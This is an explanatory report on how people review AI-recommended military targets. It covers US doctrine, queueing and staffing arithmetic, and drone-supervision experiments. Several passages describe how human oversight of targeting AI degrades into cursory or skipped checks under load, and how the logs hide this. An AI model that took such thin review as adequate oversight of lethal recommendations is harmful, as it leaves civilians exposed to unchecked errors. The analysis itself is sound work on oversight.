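# Human Review of AI-Recommended Military Targets: Decision Rates, Review Time and Feasibility

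## How a target is reviewed before an attack

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and which weapon or other action to use against it. Intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers on the staff do most of the work, each handling part of the case for an attack, and a commander or a delegate approves it. Armed forces have recently added AI decision-support systems to this process. This software gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Target review means the checks a person makes on a recommended target before anyone approves it for attack.

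CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, as saying in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds. Whether those two statements are compatible depends on how many decisions a person can properly make in an hour, which in turn depends on what a proper decision involves.

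### From detection to assessment

The fullest public accounts of the process are American. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for operations that combine several services, staffs work through six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of results. Within that cycle, they use a quicker sequence while fighting is under way: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Italy's reservation to NATO's doctrine (2016) refers to nearly the same sequence and places identification at the "fix" step. Several of the US documents cited below date from 2015 to 2018, so current rules may differ in detail.

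Detection starts when a drone camera, satellite or radar picks up something that might matter, and a reviewer decides whether to pursue it. The reviewer needs to establish only that the thing exists and resembles what the commander wants found. The reviewer can also drop it, watch it for longer, or add it to the no-strike list, which records protected places such as hospitals and schools. AI already does much of this work. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models that feed the US military's Maven system find possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. AI is appealing here because there is so much imagery. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's pictures. With that much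 imagery, people look mainly at what the software flags and are unlikely to see what it doesn't flag.

Identification establishes what the object is. In the US it is called positive identification, and it is based on observed characteristics such as appearance, electronic emissions or the response to a friend-or-foe signal. An analyst may recognise a tank by sight, but the role of a building or a person is harder to determine, and the reviewer relies on intercepted communications, informants' reports and records of movement. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns that analysts most often cannot observe a target's function directly, and that conclusions about it can involve speculation and considerable inference. A footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) attributes most incidents of collateral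 damage to misidentified targets. It cites feedback from operations but gives no figures.

AI changes the form in which a reviewer receives an identification. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) explains that a facial recognition algorithm returns only a probability, never a yes or no. Someone has to set the score above which the system reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) describes the decisions people make before a system classifies anyone: which class of persons they may lawfully attack, which method will sort individuals into that class, and which features the method will use. A reviewer looking at one name at the end of this process can check whether the person fits the features, but cannot see whether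 the features were any good.

Nomination turns an identified object into a documented case. Analysts open an electronic folder, and under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) a quality-control check follows, independent of the people who built it. The case may then go to vetting, in which intelligence agencies vote on whether the description is accurate. They examine nine elements:

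- the target's name
- its location
- its function code
- its physical description
- an account of what it does for the enemy
- its importance to the wider system it belongs to
- its component parts
- the effect that an attack should have on that system
- the sources for all of this

An agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because it has no expertise or reporting of its own. It does not vote on whether an attack would be wise or lawful.

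Commanders may skip vetting, although the 2016 standards advise against it. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional on the grounds that requiring it for every target would strain the agencies and divert effort from the cases where a mistake is most likely. So the US military was already limiting which targets received its most thorough review before the current AI systems came into wide use.

The next step, validation, addresses legal status. Operations officers and a legal adviser use the folder, the commander's guidance and the no-strike list to assess whether the candidate serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would be lawful. The attack must comply with the law of war, which includes a duty to verify targets, and with the rules of engagement, the directives on when forces may fight. The candidate's function matters again because a school or hospital can lose its protection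 if the enemy uses it for military purposes. The candidate formally becomes a target only when an authorised officer validates it. Each command limits how old the supporting intelligence may be, and a target whose intelligence exceeds that limit comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again.

Specialists then choose a weapon based on the target's size, shape and hardness and the damage the commander wants. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for the strike, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike.

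The choice of weapon shapes the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian objects. The US method comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect?
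5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Analysts estimate collateral damage through as many as five levels of analysis. At each level, they draw a hazard radius around the target. If there are no civilians or civilian objects inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, they go to the next level, usually with tighter restrictions on the weapon. The fifth level produces a casualty estimate.

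According to the Joint Chiefs, the method for estimating collateral damage does not account for weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions, or passers-by and cars whose presence nobody could predict. It also relies on someone else to identify the target. The 2015 edition reworded the first question to reflect that identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. An estimate can therefore be accurate about harm to people nearby even if the people inside the target building have been misidentified.

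For planned attacks, the commander usually hears a briefing on a draft list of prioritised targets and approves, rejects or amends the list, so one decision may cover many targets. If the expected civilian harm exceeds set criteria, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Staff condense each target's folder into a short brief along the way, so the most senior decision-maker may well see less of the underlying evidence than anyone else involved.

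Before the strike, the people carrying it out confirm that the target's identity and location still match the plan, and they keep checking during the engagement. Afterward, analysts assess, mostly from sensor footage, whether the weapon hit, what damage it did, whether it harmed civilians and whether to attack again. A confirmed hit shows that the weapon reached its aimpoint but is not evidence that the target folder was correct.

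### Planned and dynamic targeting

How long the review takes depends on when the target is identified. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staffs know about early enough to include in a plan, which in the US Air Force generally means 72 to 96 hours ahead. Each air tasking order, the document that assigns missions, normally covers 24 hours, and about five orders are in progress at any time, at stages from early strategy to assessment. Vetting has separate deadlines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow agencies ten working days for a routine response and 48 hours for an expedited one, and advise commands to submit about 20 candidate targets per session.

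Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear or change too late to be included in the plan. The whole sequence may have to fit into minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* calls it a misperception that aircraft can strike only targets requested 72 to 96 hours earlier, since dynamic targeting allows a strike within minutes of the information arriving. Both fixed and moving targets can be planned or dynamic. Planners can schedule an attack on a vehicle, and a building can become an urgent target because of who has just entered it.

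The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of rigour to dynamic targets as to deliberate ones, but accept that staffs may describe dynamic targets in less detail before an attack. Because time is short, staff carry out steps in parallel, and the air commander may delegate authority to engage, for example to the chief of the combat operations division. An armed drone can find and identify a target almost at once, after which approval may take a much shorter route. The harm estimate may come from an aircrew or a forward observer, usually as a spoken judgement. The 2015 methodology calls this field version "a degraded mode" that can increase risk. The U.S. Air Force likewise lists danger to non-combatants among the risks to weigh when there is too little time for detailed coordination.

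AI may blur the distinction between the two modes. CSET argues that decision-support software could let planners revisit the 72-hour timeline for air missions and plan faster with fewer people, while keeping human judgement. CSET bases this proposal on a case study and does not specify how much of the saved time would go to the people who check targets.

### What "targets per hour" can mean

In a hypothetical case, software flags a three-storey building as an enemy command post. An analyst confirms the detection by agreeing that the image shows a building with antennas on the roof. Vetting and validation then put the building on a target list, which means its nomination has been accepted. A commander approves the attack, and aircraft bomb three separate points of the structure. One headquarters might record this as one target struck and another as three strikes. If the analyst had rejected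 the building at the start, the rejection would still have counted as a decision, but the building would not have appeared in a tally of attacks.

A figure for "targets per hour" can refer to any of these events, and a figure for one can't be converted into a figure for another. Two figures for Maven are easy to confuse. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an average of roughly 42 an hour for the whole military campaign over that day.

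A decision rate, the number of recommendations approved or rejected per hour, is therefore informative only if readers know whether it counts one person or a team and which step of the review it covers. It also differs from review time, the time one person spends on one recommendation. For example, a deadline of ten working days to reply on twenty candidates averages two a day, but does not show whether an analyst spent six minutes or six hours reading a folder.

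### Meaningful review

Wolf notes that decision-support systems have a human in the loop by definition, since a person makes the final decision. That person's presence therefore doesn't show how well recommendations are checked. Meaningful review is a stricter standard, which requires a reviewer with the time, information, competence and authority to detect and stop a wrong recommendation. All four are necessary, so a senior officer with full authority can't meet the standard with only a one-line summary, and neither can an analyst who has read everything but can only add a comment. Competence includes understanding the software as well as the enemy, and Andersin concludes that commanders need a better technical understanding of these systems and enough time to verify their output.

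In a cursory review of the supposed command post, the reviewer sees the label, a confidence score and an overhead image, confirms that the coordinates fall on a building that is not on the no-strike list, and approves the target. A telephone exchange would pass the same checks. A disputed press report about Lavender, an Israeli system that Wolf uses as an illustration, describes an even more limited review, in which the reviewer checked only that the recommended person was male.

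A full review of a building labeled an enemy command post begins with the evidence for the label. The reviewer checks whether the intercepted radio traffic came from that building or the one beside it, whether several reports all repeat one source, and how old the newest report is. The reviewer also looks for an innocent explanation for the antennas and asks someone who knows the district. If the identification holds up, the reviewer checks whether the enemy is using the building for command now, which settles its legal status. The reviewer then considers the families on the upper floors, the hours when they are out, and whether a smaller weapon would be enough. Someone checks the target again shortly before the strike. The reviewer can delay the attack at any point.

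Even careful reviewers can misjudge how far to trust a machine's advice. Automation bias is relying on the advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when a reviewer treats the label "command post" as evidence in itself. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting or discounting the advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when a reviewer rejects a sound recommendation because the system was wrong last week. An approval rate cannot reveal either error. A reviewer who accepts 99 recommendations in 100 may be deferring to the machine or may have a very accurate one, and the only way to find out is to establish which recommendations were wrong.

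## Calculating how many decisions a reviewer can handle

Of the four requirements for meaningful review, time is the easiest to calculate. If a force states how many recommendations arrive and how many people check them, arithmetic gives the maximum time for each check.

### Workload and staffing

Workload, in its simplest form, is the time a person's tasks require divided by the time available for them. A reviewer who receives 20 recommendations an hour and needs two minutes for each has 40 minutes of work per hour, a ratio of 0.67. If the ratio is above 1, the reviewer can't finish the work in the time available. *Operator work load*, which tested three measures of workload on a large interactive computer system, found this ratio significant and easy to use. But the ratio captures only part of how demanding a job is. The definitions collected in the survey *Human Mental Workload* also cover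 effort, memory and the capacity to process information. Two reviewers with a ratio of 0.67 may have jobs of very different difficulty if one is looking at clear photographs of tanks and the other at ambiguous intercepts.

When the time available is all of a reviewer's working time, the ratio is the same as utilisation, the share of that time that arriving decisions take up. The number of reviewers follows directly. If λ recommendations arrive per hour and each takes t hours to review, they bring λt hours of work every hour. A reviewer who may spend a share ρ of each hour on them supplies ρ hours of work. The number of reviewers who must be on duty is therefore:

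N = λt / ρ

Planners set ρ below 1 because reviewers also answer calls and attend briefings, and because people perform worse when they are busy nearly all the time. In experiments with operators who redirected cruise missiles, the limit was about 70%. The table applies that limit to 1,000 decisions an hour, the rate that US Army leaders hope to reach with Maven.

| Review time | Decisions per reviewer per hour | Hours of work arriving per hour | Reviewers on duty |
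|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 126 | 5.6 | 8 |
| 45 seconds | 56 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 5 minutes | 8.4 | 83.3 | 119 |
| 30 minutes | 1.4 | 500 | 714 |

These are the numbers of reviewers on duty at any one time, so a headquarters that works around the clock in 12-hour shifts needs at least twice as many. Anyone who knows a force's decision rate and team size can also use the formula to estimate its average review time, even if the force has never published that figure. For example, ten reviewers who handle 1,000 recommendations an hour at 70% utilisation have 25 seconds for each.

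The hard part is deciding what t should be. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states the same limit as a condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' capacity. The time has to be enough for a review "at the required depth", which Naito divides into three tasks: working out what kind of statement the machine has produced, judging whether it is right, and acting on the judgement. For a supposed command post, the reviewer has to establish whether the label is based on observation or inference, check it, and write up the reasons if they reject it. Software that speeds up the checking may not speed up the other two tasks. Naito was writing about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and describes the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

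### Why delays grow before reviewers reach capacity

The staffing formula uses averages, but recommendations don't arrive evenly. Six may come in one minute and none in the next five. A reviewer with some slack can absorb the burst, but can't save idle time for targets that arrive later.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the resulting delay. In the simplest model, recommendations arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary randomly around an average. The mean wait before a review begins is:

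mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × mean review time

The mean wait is the review time multiplied by the ratio of the reviewer's busy time to spare time. It equals one review time at 50% utilisation, 2.3 at 70%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If a review takes five minutes, a target waits about 12 minutes on average at 70% utilisation and 45 minutes at 90%, by which time a vehicle may have gone. Moving from 70% to 90% adds less than a third to the reviewer's work but nearly quadruples the wait. At 100%, the queue keeps growing.

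Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general version of this formula to people who review AI output. They multiply the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c² measures how much review times vary. This factor is 1 in the simplest model and one half if every review takes the same time. A few very long cases raise it. In one of their examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but the reviewer misses some errors, which come back as lengthy corrections. As a result, when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, tasks wait longer with AI assistance than without it. Bursts of arrivals make waits longer still. Bartolucci and Vivo derived these results mathematically, using illustrative numbers, and did not test them on people.

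The simple formula assumes that each reviewer has a separate queue, which gives a mean wait of 47 seconds for the eight reviewers in the first row of the table. If they all share one queue, the standard formula for several servers gives a mean wait of about 2 seconds. A large team sharing a queue can therefore run close to capacity with little delay, and the main reason to keep its utilisation down is the effect of constant work on the reviewers.

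That holds only if any team member can take any case. A target that needs a linguist or a legal adviser has to wait for one. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore define capacity as the capacity of the scarcest reviewers, such as senior staff or specialists, rather than total headcount. Two lawyers who spend five minutes on each target can clear about 17 an hour at 70% utilisation, however many analysts send them cases.

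### When more recommendations arrive than reviewers can check

Suppose that 1,000 recommendations an hour reach ten reviewers who need 45 seconds for each. Working without a pause, they can check 800. The backlog grows by 200 an hour and stands at 1,600 by the end of an eight-hour shift. The team has four ways out:

- **Add staff.** Thirteen people could just keep up without breaks, and 18 could do it at 70% utilisation.
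- **Let targets lapse.** Each hour 200 recommendations expire unreviewed, some of them valid.
- **Shorten reviews.** At 36 seconds each, ten people can get through all 1,000.
- **Skip checks.** The reviewers check 800 recommendations as before and approve the other 200 without looking.

Extra staff show up in the headcount. Lapsed targets reduce the number of decisions and, if the headquarters records them, leave a list of expired cases. Shorter reviews and skipped checks do not show up in the usual figures, since in both cases the headquarters can report 1,000 decisions an hour, no backlog, and a human decision on every recommendation. Even the average review time is the same, at 36 seconds, whether reviewers spend 36 seconds on each of 1,000 files or 45 seconds on 800 and no time on the other 200. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need the time spent on each file and a log of which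 evidence the reviewer opened.

Reviewers can cut corners without being lazy or too trusting, because time spent on one item delays everything behind it. A reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm from a missed error will check fewer items as the queue grows, and check them less thoroughly. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer examines an item only if its apparent chance of being wrong exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of a unit of reviewer time, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. In one illustrative case, a shift towards riskier items raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so an item with a 30% chance of being wrong was no longer reviewed.

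If K stands for the deaths of a family, the threshold ought to be close to zero. It may be higher in practice because the reviewer responds to the losses that the organisation counts. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the losses from a process look smaller than they are when its errors harm people outside it. Programmers receive bug reports about faulty code, but a reviewer may never learn that a strike was wrongly approved.

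The other way to prevent overload is to control how many recommendations arrive. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which the system's output, not the staff's capacity, determines how many items each officer monitors, so officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

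An armed force can limit how many cases its reviewers receive, because it runs the software. It can require a higher score before the system nominates anyone, though the system will then miss more real targets, or it can cap the number of cases per reviewer. Naito contrasts patent offices, where anyone may submit an application, with hospitals, which control the caseload for AI-assisted diagnosis and where staffing may keep pace. Targeting is closer to the hospital case. Without such control, hiring only postpones overload. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling that capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years.

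### Wrong approvals

The number of mistakes that get through review depends on three quantities:

wrong approvals = recommendations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 10% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, they approve 20 wrong recommendations. If they catch half, they approve 50. The formula counts only the wrong recommendations that reviewers approve. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but would be useless, so a catch rate means little without the share of sound recommendations that the same reviewer rejects.

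The catch rate depends on review time. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant weaker patents when they have fewer hours per application. Bartolucci and Vivo assume a curve in which the first minutes of checking find the most errors, later minutes find fewer, and some errors survive any amount of checking. An invented example shows what such a curve implies. Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, that the evidence on the reviewer's screen could never expose a fifth of those, and that each minute of review halves the number of the rest that remain unnoticed. For 1,000 recommendations an hour, the results would be:

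| Review time | Reviewers on duty | Catch rate | Wrong approvals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8 | 16.5% | 83.5 |
| 45 seconds | 18 | 32.4% | 67.6 |
| 5 minutes | 119 | 77.5% | 22.5 |
| 30 minutes | 714 | 80.0% | 20.0 |

On these assumptions, lengthening each review from 20 seconds to five minutes requires 111 more people and prevents 61 wrong approvals an hour. Lengthening it from five minutes to 30 requires almost 600 more people and prevents between two and three more wrong approvals an hour. Beyond some point, more time with the same screen achieves very little, and the reviewer needs better information, such as a second source or someone who knows the district. Only tests on real cases could establish where that point lies.

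A headquarters would have trouble seeing any of this in its own records because, as Naito observes, an institution sees the errors its reviewers detect and not the ones they miss. Suppose the software makes 100 errors an hour, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 40% as the workload rises. Detected errors drop from 80 an hour to 40, while wrong approvals rise from 20 to 60. The log shows only the detected errors, so someone reading it could easily conclude that the software had improved.

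Improving the software may not be enough either. If the error rate halves from 10% to 5% while the number of recommendations quadruples from 1,000 to 4,000 an hour, the number of wrong ones doubles from 100 an hour to 200. Reviewers also have less time for each recommendation unless the team has grown as well.

### When several reviewers check the same target

Several people usually handle a target before an attack, but how many errors they catch together depends on whether their checks are independent. Suppose that three reviewers each catch half of the wrong recommendations and that any one of them can stop the attack. If their checks are independent, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. If all three look at the same screen and the same misleading labels deceive them, the second and third reviewers catch no errors that the first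 missed, and the three together catch only 50%.

Most real chains probably fall in between, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the wrong recommendations are easy to spot and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches half overall. Three reviewers who never speak to one another would catch 99.9% of the easy errors but only 27% of the hard ones, or about 64% of the total.

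*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general formula in the context of software security. The chance that one party makes an error and another misses it equals the product of their separate rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the two tend to fail on the same cases. The same formula gives the chance that two reviewers both miss an error. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

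Checks by separate offices are not necessarily independent, and the order of work can remove any independence they have. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's output before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. In target review, an independent second check would mean giving someone the intercepts and images without the label "command post" and asking what the building is. US vetting comes close to this when an agency contributes its own reporting.

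Ghanem also proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often a reviewer misses the software's own errors with how often the same reviewer misses errors planted by someone else. If the reviewer misses the software's own errors more often, the reviewer shares its blind spots. This matters for any armed force that tests its staff with planted errors, because reviewers who catch crude fakes may still miss the errors the software really makes.

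Three independent reviews of each of 1,000 recommendations, at 45 seconds per review, would require about 54 people on duty, compared with 18 for a single review. A reviewer who has to find separate evidence will probably need longer than 45 seconds.

### What the formulas leave out

Real cases differ in difficulty. Suppose nine recommendations in ten take 20 seconds and the tenth takes ten minutes. The average is then 78 seconds, and handling 1,000 recommendations an hour requires 31 reviewers. A planner who timed only the routine cases would have provided eight, and those eight would be under the most pressure to rush the cases that needed ten minutes.

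Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides cases between an AI and a person whose accuracy changes over a session. In one example curve, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, and then declines towards 70%. The system uses the person's accumulated workload to decide whether to hand over the next case, and it outperformed methods that treat human accuracy as constant. However, Zhang and colleagues simulated the people in these tests, using curves based on psychological research, and did not measure anyone reviewing cases.

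Interruptions and other duties also reduce capacity, often when it matters most. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine technician who must review AI-generated cyber alerts while handling weapons and tracking other vessels. They propose estimating the technician's spare capacity from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of vessels nearby and how often it manoeuvres. When capacity falls, the system would show the technician fewer low-value alerts and save the hidden ones for a later audit. Because this filtering could train people to approve whatever remains, they would also require periodic forced reviews. They present the link between these data and the quality of review as an untested hypothesis.

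Shared work can increase or reduce the staff time needed per decision. A five-minute conversation between an analyst and a lawyer uses ten minutes of staff time, but one careful investigation of a compound may settle several recommendations.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model some of these interactions by simulating a person and an AI system weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The operator's mental load rises with the rate of incoming tasks. When load exceeds a safety threshold, the model slows the tasks and reduces the AI's authority. In a simulated cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, load stayed below the threshold for the first half hour, but the balance between harm and advantage was fragile when uncertainty was high. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values themselves and tested no human operators,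 so the simulation can't show how many such assessments a real person could make.

### Models tested on people

A few models of operator capacity rest on human experiments, mostly with unmanned vehicles. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, simulated one operator supervising several vehicles and checked the simulation against an experiment with 74 participants. Vehicles waited longer when operators were busier, partly because operators were slower to notice that a vehicle needed attention. Adding that relationship made the simulation more accurate, including for combinations of vehicles it had not been built around. A staffing calculation that assumes reviewers start each case as soon as the last one closes will therefore overestimate how many cases they can handle at high utilisation.

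If people slow down when they have been too busy, holding work back can increase the amount they finish. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, model an operator whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. In their earlier experimental work, the time per task followed a U shape, with people slow after being idle, faster at a moderate load, and slow again when overworked. For an operator who slows sharply at high load, they prove that the maximum arrival rate any schedule can sustain is higher than the rate the operator achieves by working continuously. The operator can reach this maximum under a simple rule that releases the next task only when recent utilisation is below a set level. The proof does not cover how many tasks the operator gets right.

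Gupta and Srivastava (2023), in *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, studied a task closer to target review. They recruited 100 people online to look for mines in simulated underwater videos, which arrived at random and waited in a visible queue. Participants could watch a video slowly or at three times the speed. They earned points for mines found and lost points for false alarms and for every video still waiting. One group chose the speed themselves, while for another a model set it based on the queue and an estimate of the person's workload. Using the model raised the average score by 26.5%. Among other participants, who could also hand videos to a less accurate automated system, the gain was 50.3%. Because the score included the penalty for waiting videos, these gains don't measure accuracy alone.

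The participants who chose for themselves barely changed speed as the queue grew, and Gupta and Srivastava conclude that people find it hard to balance the current task against those still waiting. This fits poorly with Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction that reviewers cut back their checks in response to congestion, though it doesn't clearly refute it, since the participants were paid volunteers with clips of 5 to 15 seconds and no commander asking for results. But it suggests that reviewers may not adjust sensibly to overload if a headquarters leaves the matter to them. Gupta and Srivastava's earlier theoretical paper, *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022), assigns this responsibility to the system's designer, who should ideally control the rate of arrivals so that skipping a task is never the operator's best option.

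## Experiments on how many weapons or vehicles one operator can supervise

The 70% limit in the staffing table is borrowed from research on how many drones one person can operate. In the mid-2000s the US military needed two people to operate each Predator or Shadow drone and wanted one person to run several. Researchers built simulators to study this. The simulated vehicles mostly flew themselves, and the operator occasionally set a new goal or fixed a problem, an arrangement known as supervisory control.

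### Redirecting missiles in flight

The Tactical Tomahawk, unlike older Tomahawk cruise missiles, could change course after launch, so an operator had to choose which missile to divert when the situation changed. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a two-screen simulator of this job. One screen showed a map of the missiles and targets, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other showed a table of the missiles the operator could still redirect and a chat window for messages from superiors. Operators redirected missiles according to orders and fixed rules of engagement, and their overall score combined the speed and accuracy of their decisions.

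Cummings and Guerlain used the simulator to test 42 US Navy personnel, who supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, they performed significantly worse on three separate measures and were less aware of the situation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) therefore put one operator's capacity in this experiment at 12 missiles when they compared it with other experiments in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. Studies of air traffic controllers show a similar decline when the number of aircraft rises from 10 or 11 to 17.

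The finding about awareness is less certain than the one about performance. Cummings's 2004 article, which also covers 42 Navy participants on this simulator, reports no significant difference in awareness between workload levels. It suggests that the measurement may have been flawed, because the researchers tested awareness by sending questions through the chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a given time.

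The chat window also distracted people. The researchers repeatedly told participants that answering messages was their least important task, but many answered every question before turning to an urgent redirection. Participants who were still replying ten seconds after an alert tended to have lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.29). Cummings calls this analysis exploratory because the experiment was not designed to test it. It is still relevant to target review because staff in operations centres also handle several chat streams at once.

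### Where the 70% threshold comes from

Cummings and Guerlain also calculated each operator's utilisation. The Defense Intelligence Agency's review of this research, *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, explains that they assumed an operator can redirect only one missile at a time, and divided the time spent making changes by the length of the scenario. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a significant decline in performance, and that it could apply to other jobs.

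The missile experiment supported a number that was already a rule of thumb. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites the experiment for this number along with two older works, a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload and a 1983 book on models of human-machine interaction.

There is good evidence that performance drops well before people are busy 100% of the time, including the delays that Donmez and colleagues measured. The evidence for a sharp change at 70% is much weaker. The missile experiment compared only three numbers of missiles, in one simulator. Its measure of utilisation also treated time spent watching the map as idle. A target reviewer spends most of the day reading and thinking, and would probably count as busy for all of that time, so 70% might mean something quite different in that job.

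The Defense Intelligence Agency's review overstates the results. It gives 16 as the number of craft one person can control when only choosing destinations, although performance fell at 16. It also calls 70% utilisation "optimal", whereas the experimenters treated 70% as the point beyond which performance declines. A planner who relied on the review could aim for a workload that was the limit in the experiment. 70% is a sensible first guess for staffing calculations, but a headquarters should test it on its own reviewers.

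### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can manage. The original formula, devised for ground robots, uses neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). NT is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is how long the operator needs to restore its performance.

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 300/30 + 1, or 11 drones. After attending to the first drone, the operator spends 30 seconds on each of the other ten and returns to the first just as its five minutes run out.

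This works only if the drones need help strictly in turn and the operator never pauses. The formula gives an upper limit because the operator is busy 100% of the time at the full fan-out. Limiting that to 70% would reduce the 11 drones to seven, by the same reasoning as in the staffing formula.

Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula by adding waiting time (WT). A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

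FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds on average, the fan-out falls to 300/60 + 1, or six, a loss of almost half the operator's capacity.

To measure such delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones in attacks on air defences. Nine were reserve officer trainees or active-duty military. Each did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Dealing with a problem took 82 seconds on average. Problems waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed them. Waits caused by unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the estimated number of drones one operator could supervise in the harder session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the decision aid.

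There were four versions of the decision aid:

- a table of text
- a graphical timeline
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

The version with recommendations caused the most trouble in the harder session. Operators became absorbed in improving the future schedule and overlooked drones that needed help immediately. With the veto version, capacity still fell by 36%. The experiment shows that recommendations can take up operators' attention as well as save it, but the exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each version.

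In the harder session, each operator had to change plans at a rate of 26 an hour. Operators also had to answer commanders' questions and, in three of the four versions, arm and fire the weapons. The simulation ran several times faster than a real strike, and the workload was too much for at least some operators.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, finds that the older formulas still produce overly optimistic predictions because they don't separate what a robot can do from how its operator behaves, as the dissertation does. In the drone example, five minutes of neglect could mean that the drone flies safely for five minutes or that the operator looks at it only every five minutes.

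It also criticises the older models for assuming that a person deals with one robot at a time. In a swarm, a person gives one command to the whole group and the vehicles coordinate among themselves. The Defense Intelligence Agency's review points out that the operator's mental load then depends on the number of swarms. One person could be in charge of hundreds of vehicles without looking at any individually. Something similar happens in targeting when a commander approves a whole list of targets in one decision.

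### Why the estimates range from 1 to 12

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared nine sets of simulator results and recorded the most vehicles that one operator controlled effectively in each. The table groups the results by task.

| Operator's task | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|
| Navigate a drone and operate its camera, without aids | 1 |
| The same task, with an autopilot or audible alerts | 2 |
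| Supervise drones that propose actions (two studies) | 4 |
| Manage armed drones attacking air defences | 5 |
| Set goals for munitions that search and coordinate by themselves | 8 |
| Control air traffic | 11 |
| Redirect Tomahawk missiles | 12 |

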